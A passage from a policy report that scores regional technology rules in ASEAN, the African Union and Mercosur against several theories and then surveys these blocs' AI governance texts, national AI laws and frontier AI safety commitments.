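| Case | Years to legal effect | Members bound | Body with powers | Enforcement | Outcome |
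|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN television standard, 2007 | Never binding | 0% | None | None | Clear: 9 of 10 members kept to it |
| SADC television standard, 2010 | Never binding | 0% | None | None | Clear: most members adopted it |
| Brazil's television standard in South America, 2006–11 | No regional text | 0% | National only | None | Clear: all Mercosur members use it |
| East African roaming area, 2014 | Under 1 | 60% at launch | National | None known | Clear: capped prices, much more traffic |
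| ECOWAS roaming regulation, 2017 | Under 1 | 100% | National and regional | None known | Partial: in use between some neighbours |
| ECOWAS data protection act, 2010 | Under 1 | 100% | National and regional | One suit, which failed | Partial: probably a few extra laws |
| African position on cyberspace law, 2024 | Never binding | 0% | None | None | Partial: 55 states on record |
| ASEAN regional CERT, 2024 | Never binding | 0% | None | None | Partial: joint drills and a shared channel |
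| Mercosur roaming agreement, 2019 | Over 1; 6.3 for Brazil | 80% | National | None | None by the end of 2025 |
| Malabo Convention, 2014 | Almost 9 | 29% | National | None known | None clear |
| ASEAN data protection framework, 2016 | Never binding | 0% | None | None | None clear |
| ASEAN's adoption of the UN cyber norms, 2018 | Never binding | 0% | None | None | None clear |

The table omits the two newest trade texts, ASEAN's digital economy agreement and the African digital trade protocol, because it is too early to judge their results.

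Adding the five measures into a single score would be a mistake, because a rule could earn most of its points just for being legally binding. The three television cases created no regional legal duty, yet they account for three of the four clear outcomes. The two ECOWAS rules bind every member and have had partial results. There is no public record of a court, regulator or tribunal penalising anyone for breaking one of these twelve regional rules. Mercosur's arbitrators did rule against Brazil over pesticides, so such rulings are possible, but an exporter backed that case.

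### The ECOWAS data protection act, scored step by step

ECOWAS leaders adopted the act in February 2010. Acts of this kind bind members without national ratification, so the first entry is "under 1". The duty covered all 15 members at the time and covers the 12 that remain, which gives 100%. The share of members that have passed a data protection law belongs in the last column, because those laws are at most a result of the duty.

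The ECOWAS court can rule against a member government. In countries that have set up a national authority, that authority can penalise organisations.

Scoring enforcement takes more care. The Nigerian lawyer's suit reached judgment, but it doesn't count as enforcement because the ECOWAS court found no breach to correct. Nigeria's penalties against Meta don't count either, because they were imposed under national law.

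Four ECOWAS members had data protection laws before the act. Of the other 11, six (55%) had one by about 2020. Outside ECOWAS, 15 of 39 African countries had one by then, but Mauritius, Morocco and Tunisia had legislated before 2010. Excluding those three leaves 12 of 36, or 33%. At that rate, three or four of the 11 ECOWAS members would have passed laws, rather than six. The act may therefore account for two or three laws, minus whatever France's data regulator contributed, so "partial" seems a fair entry for the outcome.

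### Matching and cheating

Some agreements are easy to keep because nobody gains by leaving. Suppose two neighbouring countries are choosing a television standard. Each gets 3 points if both pick its favourite, 2 if both pick the other's favourite and nothing if they pick different standards. They may argue for years about which to choose, but once they agree, a country that switches alone gets nothing.

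Now suppose the same neighbours promise to stop overcharging each other's travellers. Each gets 3 points if both keep the promise and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps it, that country gets 0 and the other gets 4, because the other's travellers call cheaply while it still overcharges visitors. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma, each country does better by breaking the promise whatever its neighbour does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it.

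Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguishes the agreements that solve these two problems. The first problem needs only coordination, for which a convention such as a common railway gauge is enough. The second needs collaboration, a more formal arrangement in which the parties have to define cheating and be able to spot it, as in an arms control treaty.

The television cases fit the theory well. Stein expects a country that leaves a coordination arrangement to do so openly, either hoping to change what the others do or because it dislikes the result. The Philippines and Botswana both announced their choices. However, leaving did not hurt the Philippines as the simple version of the game suggests it would, because the country matched Japan and Brazil instead of its neighbours and expected to buy set-top boxes at half the price. A country's outcome depends on the size of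 the group it joins, which need not be its regional bloc.

The kind of problem can also change over time, so a subject that needs only coordination today may need collaboration later. In Stein's example, governments had long claimed unused radio frequencies and registered them, which worked while there was room. As more states became independent and the bands filled up, some newcomers feared getting no frequency and demanded advance planning.

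Roaming looks like a collaboration problem, and East Africa's solution was easy to check because any customer could compare the cap of ten cents a minute with a bill. But the theory is less useful for explaining the failures in the table, because most of them happened before anyone had a chance to cheat. Mercosur's committee had not chosen a start date for the rule against roaming charges, so phone companies were not breaking it. Most African governments never joined the Malabo Convention, and they had little reason either to ratify it or to cheat on it.

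### Choosing hard or soft law

Hard law in the full sense creates a legal duty, states it precisely and lets an outside body interpret it. A binding text can still be weak if it is vague or no outside body can interpret it. The Malabo Convention is a treaty, but its cybersecurity duties are loosely worded and it has no court to interpret them, so it is softer than its form suggests.

Governments can have good reasons to choose either hard or soft law. Hard law makes a promise more believable because breaking it has more serious consequences, but it takes longer to negotiate and requires governments to give up more control. Soft law lets governments learn about a new subject before they commit themselves, and makes compromise easier between states of very different size and wealth. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, argue that soft law can be enough for simple coordination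 problems. Abbott (2000), in *International “Standards” and International Governance*, similarly traces differences in how states and companies govern standards to the problems they face.

This predicts the legal form of the cases in the table fairly well. None of the television arrangements was a binding regional rule, while all three roaming arrangements involved binding rules. It predicts the results less well, since the ECOWAS roaming regulation is about as binding as regional law gets in these blocs but has produced only partial results.

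Supporters of soft law also hope that it will lead to firmer rules. ASEAN adopted its data protection framework in 2016 and, ten years later, signed a binding agreement that covers personal data. That order is encouraging, but trade officials negotiated the agreement for their own reasons, and no public evidence shows that they needed the framework to do it.

### Adapting foreign rules

ASEAN often changes a foreign rule before adopting it. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread*, calls this localization, meaning that local actors reshape a foreign idea to fit their existing beliefs and practices. The model comes from the region's early history, when Southeast Asian rulers borrowed Indian ideas about kingship because these raised their authority, but kept older beliefs about a ruler's personal spiritual power.

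Acharya tests the idea on two proposals that reached ASEAN in the 1990s. The first grew out of European thinking about "common security" during the Cold War, which its supporters in Asia reworked as "cooperative security". It could build on the way ASEAN already worked, and ASEAN responded by holding formal security dialogues and taking a central role in a new security body for the wider Asia-Pacific. The second, "flexible engagement", would have loosened the ban on interfering in members' internal affairs. That threatened one of ASEAN's basic principles, and the proposal produced only weak instruments.

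On this account, a foreign idea does best when the existing order is still respected but no longer quite adequate, when local people who aren't seen as agents of outsiders promote it, and when they can remove the parts that don't fit. It also helps if adopting the idea brings local practices wider recognition.

ASEAN's treatment of the UN cyber norms follows the pattern closely. Its optional checklist lets a government take part without letting others judge it. ASEAN's data protection framework borrowed its principles from APEC and added broad exemptions. The theory explains why ASEAN accepted both texts, but the table shows no clear outcome for either. Adapting a rule to local practice may also remove the parts that would have changed how governments behave.

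The theory is also hard to disprove after the event, because almost any amended text can count as localization. It is more useful for making predictions. If a proposal requires one ASEAN government to judge another, members will probably remove that requirement or reject the proposal.

### Organisations that persist without progress

Regional organisations rarely close, even when they achieve little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard model predicted. The model used the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. A "zombie" stayed active, but its members traded less than the model predicted. About 52% of the organisations were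 alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were effectively dead.

Gray classes ASEAN, Mercosur and SADC as living organisations rather than zombies, so the weak results in the table need another explanation. The article argues that organisations do better when their secretariats can attract good staff and act independently, but ASEAN does not fit that pattern well. Gray measured the appeal of a secretariat's location by the hardship allowance that the US State Department pays its employees there. The allowance was 25% in Jakarta, where ASEAN has its secretariat, while Gaborone, where SADC has its headquarters, had none. ASEAN also received the second-lowest rating for independence on a six-step scale. One exception does not overturn a statistical pattern, but it suggests that a weak secretariat is not enough to explain weak technology rules.

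The idea may work better for parts of a bloc. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) replaces the three categories with life, stagnation, change and decline, and applies them to sub-agencies as well as whole organisations. Mercosur's body on information security, which has left few public traces since 2014, would probably count as stagnant or in decline. But a quiet body can be worth keeping. The organisation that coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe kept meeting after it lost its main purpose in the 1950s, which gave its members a place to negotiate its conversion into the OECD in 1961.

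Gray also warns that a busy organisation may achieve little, which is worth remembering when assessing a secretariat that services more than a thousand meetings a year. The brief separates weak political demand, where members do not want to act, from weak capacity, where they do but lack the staff or skills. Neither more money nor a new procedure can substitute for agreement between governments. The Malabo Convention stalled mostly for lack of demand. An ASEAN member that wants to test its neighbours' telecommunications equipment but has no accredited laboratory has a capacity problem, which a donor could fix.

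### Testing five conditions

These theories and the earlier cases suggest five conditions that might help a regional rule succeed. In the table below, "gain by matching" means that a member loses immediately if it matches nobody else. An "outside offer" is money or market access that a foreign power offers in return for joining.

| Case | Outcome | Gain by matching | Lead state pays | Outside offer | Agencies exist | Little control lost |
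|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN television | Clear | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| SADC television | Clear | Yes | No | Mixed | Yes | Yes |
| South American television | Clear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| East African roaming | Clear | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| ECOWAS roaming | Partial | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| ECOWAS data act | Partial | No | No | Partly | Few | No |
| African cyber position | Partial | No | No | No | Few | Yes |
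| ASEAN regional CERT | Partial | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mercosur roaming | None | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Malabo Convention | None | No | No | No | Some | No |
| ASEAN data framework | None | No | No | No | Some | Yes |
| ASEAN cyber norms | None | No | No | No | Most | Yes |

The condition that countries gain by matching each other's standards has the best record, since all three cases that meet it have clear outcomes. East African roaming is a counterexample, because it succeeded without meeting the condition. The Philippines and Botswana show that a country can want a widely used standard and still not choose the one its neighbours use. The gains from matching also did not get receivers into homes on time, as at least five ASEAN members missed their 2015 date for ending analogue television.

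The ASEAN CERT opened after years of talks because a lead state paid for it, and Brazil probably helped to spread its television standard by promising Peru credit. But ASEAN and SADC agreed on television standards, and three East African governments cut roaming prices, without anyone paying the others to join. One government can also pay for an office much more easily than it can make its neighbours disclose their failures. Singapore promoted the UN cyber norms, with no clear effect on how other members behave.

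Offers from outside powers can split a bloc as well as unite it. Japanese loans helped to unite South America because Brazil was promoting the same standard. In southern Africa, Japanese and Brazilian lobbying led Botswana to choose a different standard from its neighbours. The European Commission helped pay for SADC's model data protection law, but more than a decade later some members still had only drafts. East African roaming succeeded without an offer from an outside power. The EU's adequacy decisions influenced Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil, but the EU dealt with each country separately and no common Mercosur law followed.

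Every clear outcome came where national agencies already existed, so having them looks close to necessary. The ECOWAS data act is a partial exception, because it probably prompted a few countries to legislate before they had an authority. Existing agencies are not sufficient, since all four founders of Mercosur had telecommunications regulators when they signed their roaming agreement.

Governments are quick to accept rules that take away little of their control, but this helps explain adoption much more than results. The ASEAN data framework and the cyber norms required members to give up almost nothing and have no clear outcome. East African governments gave up surcharges on regional calls and got one of the best results in the table.

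The three roaming cases have the same entries for all five conditions but three different outcomes, so something else must have mattered. One difference is how much each agreement left for later. Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda fixed the price and started without the governments that were not ready. ECOWAS left tariffs to negotiations between operators, and Mercosur left the starting date to a committee. This looks like a promising sixth condition, but it comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

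### How far to trust the scores

Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and three of the cases share one. The three television cases are also not fully independent, because the same foreign sellers were promoting much the same technologies in the same years. The support for gaining by matching may therefore amount to little more than one good example. Some entries also depend on judgment. If a reader rated the ECOWAS data act a clear success, existing agencies would no longer look close to necessary.

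This selection of cases probably makes the blocs look more successful than they are. Governments publicise what they finish, while ASEAN's blocked proposals and Mercosur's neglected rules leave little public record. A fairer sample would take every technology text that a bloc adopted in a given year and track what happened to each. But secrecy can also hide successes, such as a private warning that prevented an attack.

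The hardest problem is knowing what governments would have done anyway. Many African countries with no regional duty to pass data protection laws passed them in the same years as the ECOWAS members, so the worked example needed a comparison group. The ASEAN television standard has no such group. ASEAN's ministers chose DVB-T partly because it was already the most widely adopted system, and Stein notes that countries sometimes share a standard because each wanted it. To tell how much the 2007 meeting in Jakarta contributed, we would need to know which system each government was planning to buy before it.

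## What the blocs have agreed on artificial intelligence

ASEAN, the African Union and Mercosur have adopted no agreements specifically on artificial intelligence that bind governments. Their trade agreements include some binding provisions on AI, but these are loosely worded. Most of the AI texts cover everyday uses, such as bank lending decisions and school tutoring programs. They contain little about models that might help someone build a weapon or that might escape their developers' control.

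| Text or body | Adopted by | Closest it comes to severe risks | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercosur digital integration declaration, December 2021 | Presidents | Names security among its commitments | No common AI rules |
| Mercosur human rights principles, November 2023 | Human rights ministers | Mentions military and dual-use technology | Mercosur's parliament cited them in 2026 |
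| ASEAN guide, February 2024 | Digital ministers | Advises human control where harm could be serious | A supplement on generative AI |
| AU strategy, July 2024 | Foreign ministers | Calls for safety and security standards | More national strategies |
| ASEAN generative AI guide, January 2025 | Digital ministers | Recommends testing and incident reporting | No published count of users |
| Kigali declaration, April 2025 | About 50 African governments | General support for safe AI | Fund announced, little sign of money |
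| ASEAN AI Safety Network, October 2025 | Leaders | Aims to reduce AI's "associated risks" | Host chosen, no known published output |
| Mercosur Parliament recommendation, April 2026 | Regional parliament | Opposes leaving critical decisions wholly to AI | No known reply from governments |
| Mercosur communiqué, December 2026 | Presidents | Human oversight of AI in education | Too recent to tell |

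### ASEAN's two guides

ASEAN's digital ministers released the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in Singapore in February 2024. Singapore led the drafting, and the text closely follows its own voluntary framework for companies, down to the main headings. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and advises companies on how to apply them.

Much of the advice concerns how much a person should be involved in a decision. A company first estimates how likely its system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. If both are low, as when a shop's website recommends shoes, the system can act alone. If a mistake could kill someone, as in a cancer diagnosis, a person should make the final decision. For cases in between, a person can supervise and step in when necessary, like a driver who ignores the satellite navigation because the road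 ahead is flooded.

This is sensible for a hospital but covers little of frontier AI. A hospital can judge a diagnostic tool by its errors, but it cannot tell whether the underlying general-purpose model would also explain how to make a nerve agent. The guide covers only what it calls traditional AI and excludes military uses, so the question did not arise.

A supplement in January 2025 extended the guide to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It lists six risks, including false answers, deepfakes, leaks of confidential information and built-in bias. Its recommendations to governments come closer to frontier AI safety than anything else ASEAN has adopted. They cover third-party testing, incident reporting, security, and research on keeping models aligned with what people intend. The supplement's structure, like the guide's, comes from a Singaporean framework.

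ASEAN's officials have already recommended the practice that the AI incident rule imagined earlier would require, so the debate would be about whether to make it mandatory. However, both guides are voluntary, and ASEAN has not published how many companies follow either one.

### The European campaign for stricter rules

In July 2023 Reuters reported that European Union officials had held talks with at least ten Asian governments, including Singapore and the Philippines, to encourage rules like those in the EU's AI Act. The act bans a few uses of AI and places legal duties on others according to their risk. Most of the governments responded politely but preferred to wait.

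That October, Reuters described a confidential draft of the ASEAN guide, which officials had sent to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The draft was voluntary, had no list of unacceptable uses, and encouraged companies to consider cultural differences. The guide that ministers released four months later was also voluntary and had no such list.

Technology executives welcomed the draft, but the companies probably got what most of ASEAN's governments already wanted. ASEAN had chosen the same voluntary form for data protection in 2016, and in 2023 none of its members had a general AI law on which to build binding regional rules. The EU was also asking others to align with an act that its own negotiators did not agree on until December 2023.

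The campaign looks less of a failure at national level. Viet Nam has since passed a law that sorts AI systems by risk and attaches duties to the riskier ones, and Brazil's Senate has approved a bill that does the same. European data protection rules also spread more through national parliaments than through regional bodies.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and promoted the new ASEAN AI Safety Network. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, delivered that August, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao (2025) called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network and linked it to the bloc's Responsible AI Roadmap. He also described a shared consensus that "AI must not surpass or replace humans". Governments are very unlikely to have agreed to that literally, because AI already surpasses people at many tasks. Read as a statement that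 people should stay in charge, it is stronger than anything in the two guides, but it comes from a speech.

In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Its opening lines reaffirm their interest in unlocking AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). The network is to promote good practice, training, research and partnerships with industry and foreign governments, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, also promised common frameworks for AI governance and safety (The Sun, *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* notes that the declaration explicitly includes civil society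 groups, which many ASEAN texts do not.

None of these functions gives the network power over a company. Like ASEAN's regional CERT, it cannot demand access to a model, order a test or require a developer to report an incident.

Singapore has said how much it will spend on the CERT. *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, from the Malaysian government's digital agency, MyDIGITAL, describes a permanent secretariat hosted by Malaysia, but the country does not appear to have published a budget or staff numbers for it. A small office could still be useful if it had two or three people who understood how to test models, but an office with only event organisers would do very little for safety.

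Its timetable has also been vague. In October 2025 Gobind said the headquarters would open early the next year, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). The following January, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the leaders' declaration, and Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reported the same location. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that Gobind was by then describing the network as a platform for cooperation on capacity building, among other things. Almost a year later, the network is not known to have published a model test, a common framework or a summary of incidents. It may have done some of this work privately, and the CERT took four years to open, so calling the network a failure already would be harsh.

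Singapore ran the most practical regional test. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator recruited people from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam, to try to make four language models produce biased answers. Working in English and their own languages, they found stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and nationality that testing in English alone would have missed. But a volunteer who speaks Thai can recognise an insult to Thai women much more easily than a dangerous step in instructions for making a virus. Testing for dangerous instructions needs specialists and tighter security.

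### Partnerships announced in Manila

In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said that the Philippines would propose a legal framework for AI to ASEAN in 2026, its year as the bloc's chair. The framework would be based on Philippine draft legislation. Romualdez lost the speakership in 2025. Reports of the November 2026 summit in Manila describe new AI partnerships with Australia and Japan but do not mention a legal framework.

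Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a digital cooperation package on 16 November. According to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026), the package is meant to reduce regulatory and technical barriers, develop AI safety standards and train workers, but Albanese gave few details of its funding or how it would work. He told the leaders that humans "must remain in control of AI". His government has promised a bill in early 2027 that would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls throughout development.

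That bill may matter more to Southeast Asia than the package does. If developers have to let independent evaluators test a model before offering it in Australia, a regulator in Jakarta or Manila could ask for the same results with little extra work for anyone. The regulator would not need its own laboratory or a new ASEAN agreement. But Australia has not passed the bill, and a developer might refuse to share results with a government that had no legal right to them.

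A day later, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced that Japan and ASEAN had started a partnership on AI safety and security to deal with new dangers from the technology's rapid development. She also promised to advance a joint initiative to create AI with ASEAN and a plan for a digital corridor, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Russian state and has no obvious reason to flatter Tokyo, so its report of the announcement is probably reliable. The report includes no budget, list of projects or promise by ASEAN's members in return.

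Both partners had just signed a declaration led by the United States on protecting AI supply chains, which China currently dominates. This could make the partnerships awkward, because an ASEAN government that buys Chinese models and equipment might accept Japanese training in model testing but refuse a joint standard that seemed designed to exclude its supplier. If outside help arrives, the most useful kind would be evaluators seconded to Kuala Lumpur, because the network's most visible shortage is staff.

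### The African strategy and its timetable

The AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is much broader than ASEAN's guides. The AU Commission drafted it, communications ministers endorsed it in June 2024, and foreign ministers endorsed it in Accra that July. The AU's development agency had separately produced a white paper on AI, so two AU bodies had already worked on the subject.

The strategy puts development first, presenting AI as a way to improve farming, health care and education. It calls on governments to build the data, skills and computing power this would require. Its section on risk covers bias, lost jobs, disinformation, threats to African cultures and the use of AI in conflict. It also encourages technical standards for safety and security. It does not single out the developers of the most capable models or describe what a government should do if one of those models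 proved dangerous.

This order of priorities is easy to defend. A health minister in Malawi has more urgent uses for a hundred trained engineers than evaluating an American model that its developer has already tested. But if a frontier model made it easier to attack a bank or a power grid, African institutions would be exposed whether or not their governments had AI projects, and few have spare staff to respond.

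The strategy's first phase, which began in 2025, ends this month. Governments were to use it to write national strategies, set up institutions to govern AI and find money. The main projects follow in a second phase from 2028. The first phase's results are uneven. A growing number of African states, perhaps twenty, have national AI strategies, but several, including Mauritius, Egypt and Rwanda, wrote theirs before the continental one existed. Counting strategies also has the same problem as counting data protection laws, because a government can adopt either without hiring anyone to carry it out.

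Agreeing on texts has been easier than raising money. At a summit hosted by Rwanda in Kigali in April 2025, about fifty African governments endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which announced a $60 billion AI fund and a council to guide the continent's work. The fund was to combine public, private and charitable money and would be roughly a hundred times the AU's annual budget. There is little public sign that anyone has paid in a large share of it. The declaration is a political text outside the AU's treaty system, so no government has to report on its progress.

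The AU has not adopted a common position on AI comparable to its common position on international law in cyberspace. Its Peace and Security Council has held sessions on AI since 2024 and has called for such a position, with an emphasis on conflict and stability. No AU body is known to have drafted an AI treaty. The closest proposals would amend the Malabo Convention.

### Influence abroad and authority at home

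Spiniello nevertheless sees the AU as a possible source of global norms. The argument starts from the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, where every member state could take part but a few countries and companies still controlled the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts that delegates used. Spiniello accepts Bradford's point that legal influence depends on material factors, such as access to a market or the cost of changing supplier. The AU's contribution would come from reading its AI strategy alongside the Malabo Convention, its data policy framework and its principles on freedom of expression, because together these documents give African delegates a shared set of priorities.

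Whitehead (2026) is much more pessimistic in *When Governance Architecture Is Not Governance*, an op-ed whose summary reads, "Africa's AI momentum is real. The governance beneath it is not." The title distinguishes having strategies, councils and frameworks from being able to govern with them, and this distinction applies to all three blocs.

Both can be right, because influence at the UN and authority over companies require different things. Fifty-five governments can affect the wording of a UN resolution if they agree on a text and vote together. To stop a bank in Lusaka from using an unsafe system, Zambia needs a law, an inspector and a willingness to confront the bank.

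The charge is better supported so far on frontier AI safety. The cyberspace position shows that the AU can prepare a common text quickly, but it has no equivalent on AI to take into negotiations. The Malabo Convention, one of the four documents in Spiniello's framework, binds fewer than a third of AU members. The Commission is understaffed and would also struggle to follow several sets of AI talks at once. An agreed African position on severe risks would strengthen Spiniello's case considerably, even if no national authority had yet enforced anything.

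### Mercosur's declarations

Mercosur's presidents addressed the subject first, on 17 December 2021, when they adopted a declaration on digital integration. In it they stressed the need for convergence on new technologies, with common definitions and rules for members and associated states. Five years later the bloc has no common rules on AI and has had trouble with the definitions.

Two years later, the members' human rights ministers and senior officials issued the fullest official text, Mercosur's *Declaración de Ministros y Altas Autoridades sobre Derechos Humanos* (2023). Its 17 points range from universal internet access to the preservation of Indigenous knowledge. Several concern discrimination, including calls for facial recognition to work without racial bias and for people to have somewhere to complain when technology violates their rights.

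The declaration is cautious even about modest duties. Under it, a delivery company in Montevideo that uses an algorithm to assign jobs should tell its riders how the algorithm works, but only as far as it is able and as national law provides. The preamble addresses the most serious dangers only in a brief reference to military and dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses). The ministers were mostly concerned about AI that treats people unfairly. This was a reasonable worry for human rights officials, and such treatment had far more documented victims in 2023 than AI escaping human control.

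Such a declaration does little to constrain a government, as Argentina's case shows. The officials met in Brasilia on 24 November 2023, five days after Javier Milei won Argentina's presidential election and about two weeks before he took office. Milei had no part in the principles that the outgoing government's representatives accepted, and because the declaration created no legal duty, he did not have to withdraw from it.

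In April 2026, Mercosur's parliament tried to move the bloc towards legislation on AI. The parliament can only recommend, so it addressed its Recommendation 03/2026 to the Common Market Council, which can make decisions. Parlamento del MERCOSUR's *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) proposes basic guidelines for national AI laws. Its ten principles come from a recommendation that UNESCO's 193 members adopted in 2021. They include that benefits should outweigh potential harm and that people should not leave critical decisions entirely to AI.

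The parliamentarians also observed that self-regulation had proved insufficient, by AI developers' own account. They wanted states and companies to monitor systems at every stage from design onwards, and a human to make the final decision on medical diagnosis and treatment.

The text is less clear on its most important points, which are who supervises AI and how AI is defined. Article 5 first provides for an authority to supervise AI "in Mercosur" but then leaves each member to define its own, which would mean five authorities. The preamble defines AI by what a system produces, while the articles define it by tasks that need human intelligence. A court could work with either definition. The recommendation has no thresholds for powerful models, no duty to test them for dangerous abilities and no procedure for reporting incidents between countries. Even if the Council made it a binding decision,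 it would still have to wait, as usual, for every member to incorporate it.

The presidents do not appear to be in a hurry. In their June 2026 communiqué, two months after the recommendation, they called the digital agenda strategic and welcomed an agreement to recognise one another's electronic identification, but did not mention AI (Mercosur (2026)). A second communiqué, issued the same day with the associated states, mentioned AI once, in a list with compatible digital systems and the training of skilled people (Mercosur (2026)).

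Earlier texts were similar. In December 2024 the members took note of a seminar on blockchain and AI in trade (Mercosur, 2024), and their joint text with the associated states treated AI as an opportunity for Indigenous peoples and vulnerable groups (Mercosur, 2024). One of the few practical products is a publication to help small firms adopt AI, which the Brazilian government led after an online seminar in August 2025. The publication mentions unfinished regulation mainly as another obstacle to adoption.

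AI appeared again in the communiqué with the associated states at the Montevideo summit on 4 December 2026. The presidents committed to responsible and transparent use of AI in education, with human oversight and protection of personal data, according to La Nación's *Mercosur destaca la transición democrática en Paraguay* (2026). Diario Panorama's *Mercosur* (2026) adds that they valued digital transformation as a way to attract investment and make the bloc more competitive. Infobae's *La cumbre del Mercosur concluye con acuerdos comerciales* (2026) listed AI last among the topics in its subheading, after drug trafficking, social inclusion and migration.

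Mercosur chose education, where ministries can already set their own rules for classroom software, so no developer has to change a model and no member gives up control. In their speeches, the presidents showed even less interest in AI. The only digital proposal reported in Xinhua's *Cumbre del Mercosur expone diferencias sobre flexibilización comercial del bloque* (2026) is a call for better connectivity from Bolivia's president, Rodrigo Paz Pereira.

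### National laws that go further

In December 2025, Viet Nam became the first ASEAN member to pass a comprehensive AI law, which took effect in March 2026. The law sorts systems into three risk levels and applies to both Vietnamese and foreign companies operating in the country. After a serious incident, those responsible must act to fix or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. Systems already running have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance, so there is hardly any enforcement to assess yet.

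The levels depend mostly on what a system is used for and whom it could harm. Strict duties would therefore apply when a Vietnamese hospital used a frontier model to choose treatments, but not when the model was trained in California. This limit is understandable, since Vietnam has no frontier laboratory. Even so, a Vietnamese official who learned of a serious AI incident would have a legal basis for demanding answers, which neither ASEAN's guides nor its safety network provides.

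Most of Viet Nam's neighbours have preferred voluntary guidance, although Malaysia has been preparing a bill. Singapore will have to work with these differences when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, has promised to align the members' approaches to AI governance and to invest in shared language models and governance toolkits (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). But her main priority is getting more small businesses to use AI. She also warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", arguing that few countries could own every part of the technology and that they should focus on being able to govern it and choose their suppliers. A shared incident report form would suit her plan to align the members' approaches, since Viet Nam could require companies to use it and Singapore could just recommend it.

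Brazil's bill goes further than Viet Nam's law on general-purpose models. The Senate approved it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies took it up in 2025. It would ban some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring by the state, and place duties on high-risk ones. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk would have to document how they tested for and reduced foreseeable dangers. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. The maximum fine for each violation would be R$50 million (about $9 million) or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil.

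Brazil's bill defines systemic risk mainly by the effect on people's rights, so a regulator would need to issue guidance making clear that help with biological weapons counts. Even so, the bill is closer to a frontier AI safety law than any text Mercosur has adopted. Its slow passage is also a warning about national capacity, because Brazil has spent more than three years on the subject despite having a detailed bill, an established data protection authority and a market that no large developer wants to lose.

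In Argentina, by contrast, Milei has courted American technology executives since 2024 with the promise of light regulation, cheap energy and a cool climate for data centres. In October 2025 OpenAI and the Argentine company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre project in Patagonia that could be worth up to $25 billion. The letter doesn't guarantee that the project will be built, and it may never reach that size. Still, the government now has a potential investment to lose if a regional rule makes Argentina look less welcoming.

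Milei signed the December communiqué, including its passage on human oversight in education, at no cost to investors. But a Mercosur version of Brazil's bill would impose obligations on the companies he hopes to attract, and his government could veto it.

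## Which members have joined frontier AI safety commitments

Nine of the 71 member states have joined at least one worldwide text or body concerned mainly with frontier AI risks. They are Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore in ASEAN; Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and South Africa in the African Union; and Brazil in Mercosur. A few more have signed broader summit declarations. Neither ASEAN nor Mercosur is known to have signed any of these texts as an organisation, but the AU's Commission has signed one.

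| Text or body | ASEAN | African Union | Mercosur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 3: Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 1: Brazil |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 3: Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 0 |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | 1: Singapore | 1: Kenya | 0 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 4: Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand | 7: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa; also the AU Commission | 2: Brazil, Uruguay |
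| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Several | Several | At least 1 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 1: Singapore | 2: Kenya, South Africa | 0 |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | 0 | 1: Sierra Leone | 0 |

These counts partly reflect which governments attended the summits. Britain invited a small group of governments to Bletchley Park, and most of the same ones went to Seoul. Laos and Paraguay probably never had the chance to sign either text, so their missing signatures are not evidence that they objected.

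### Bletchley and Seoul

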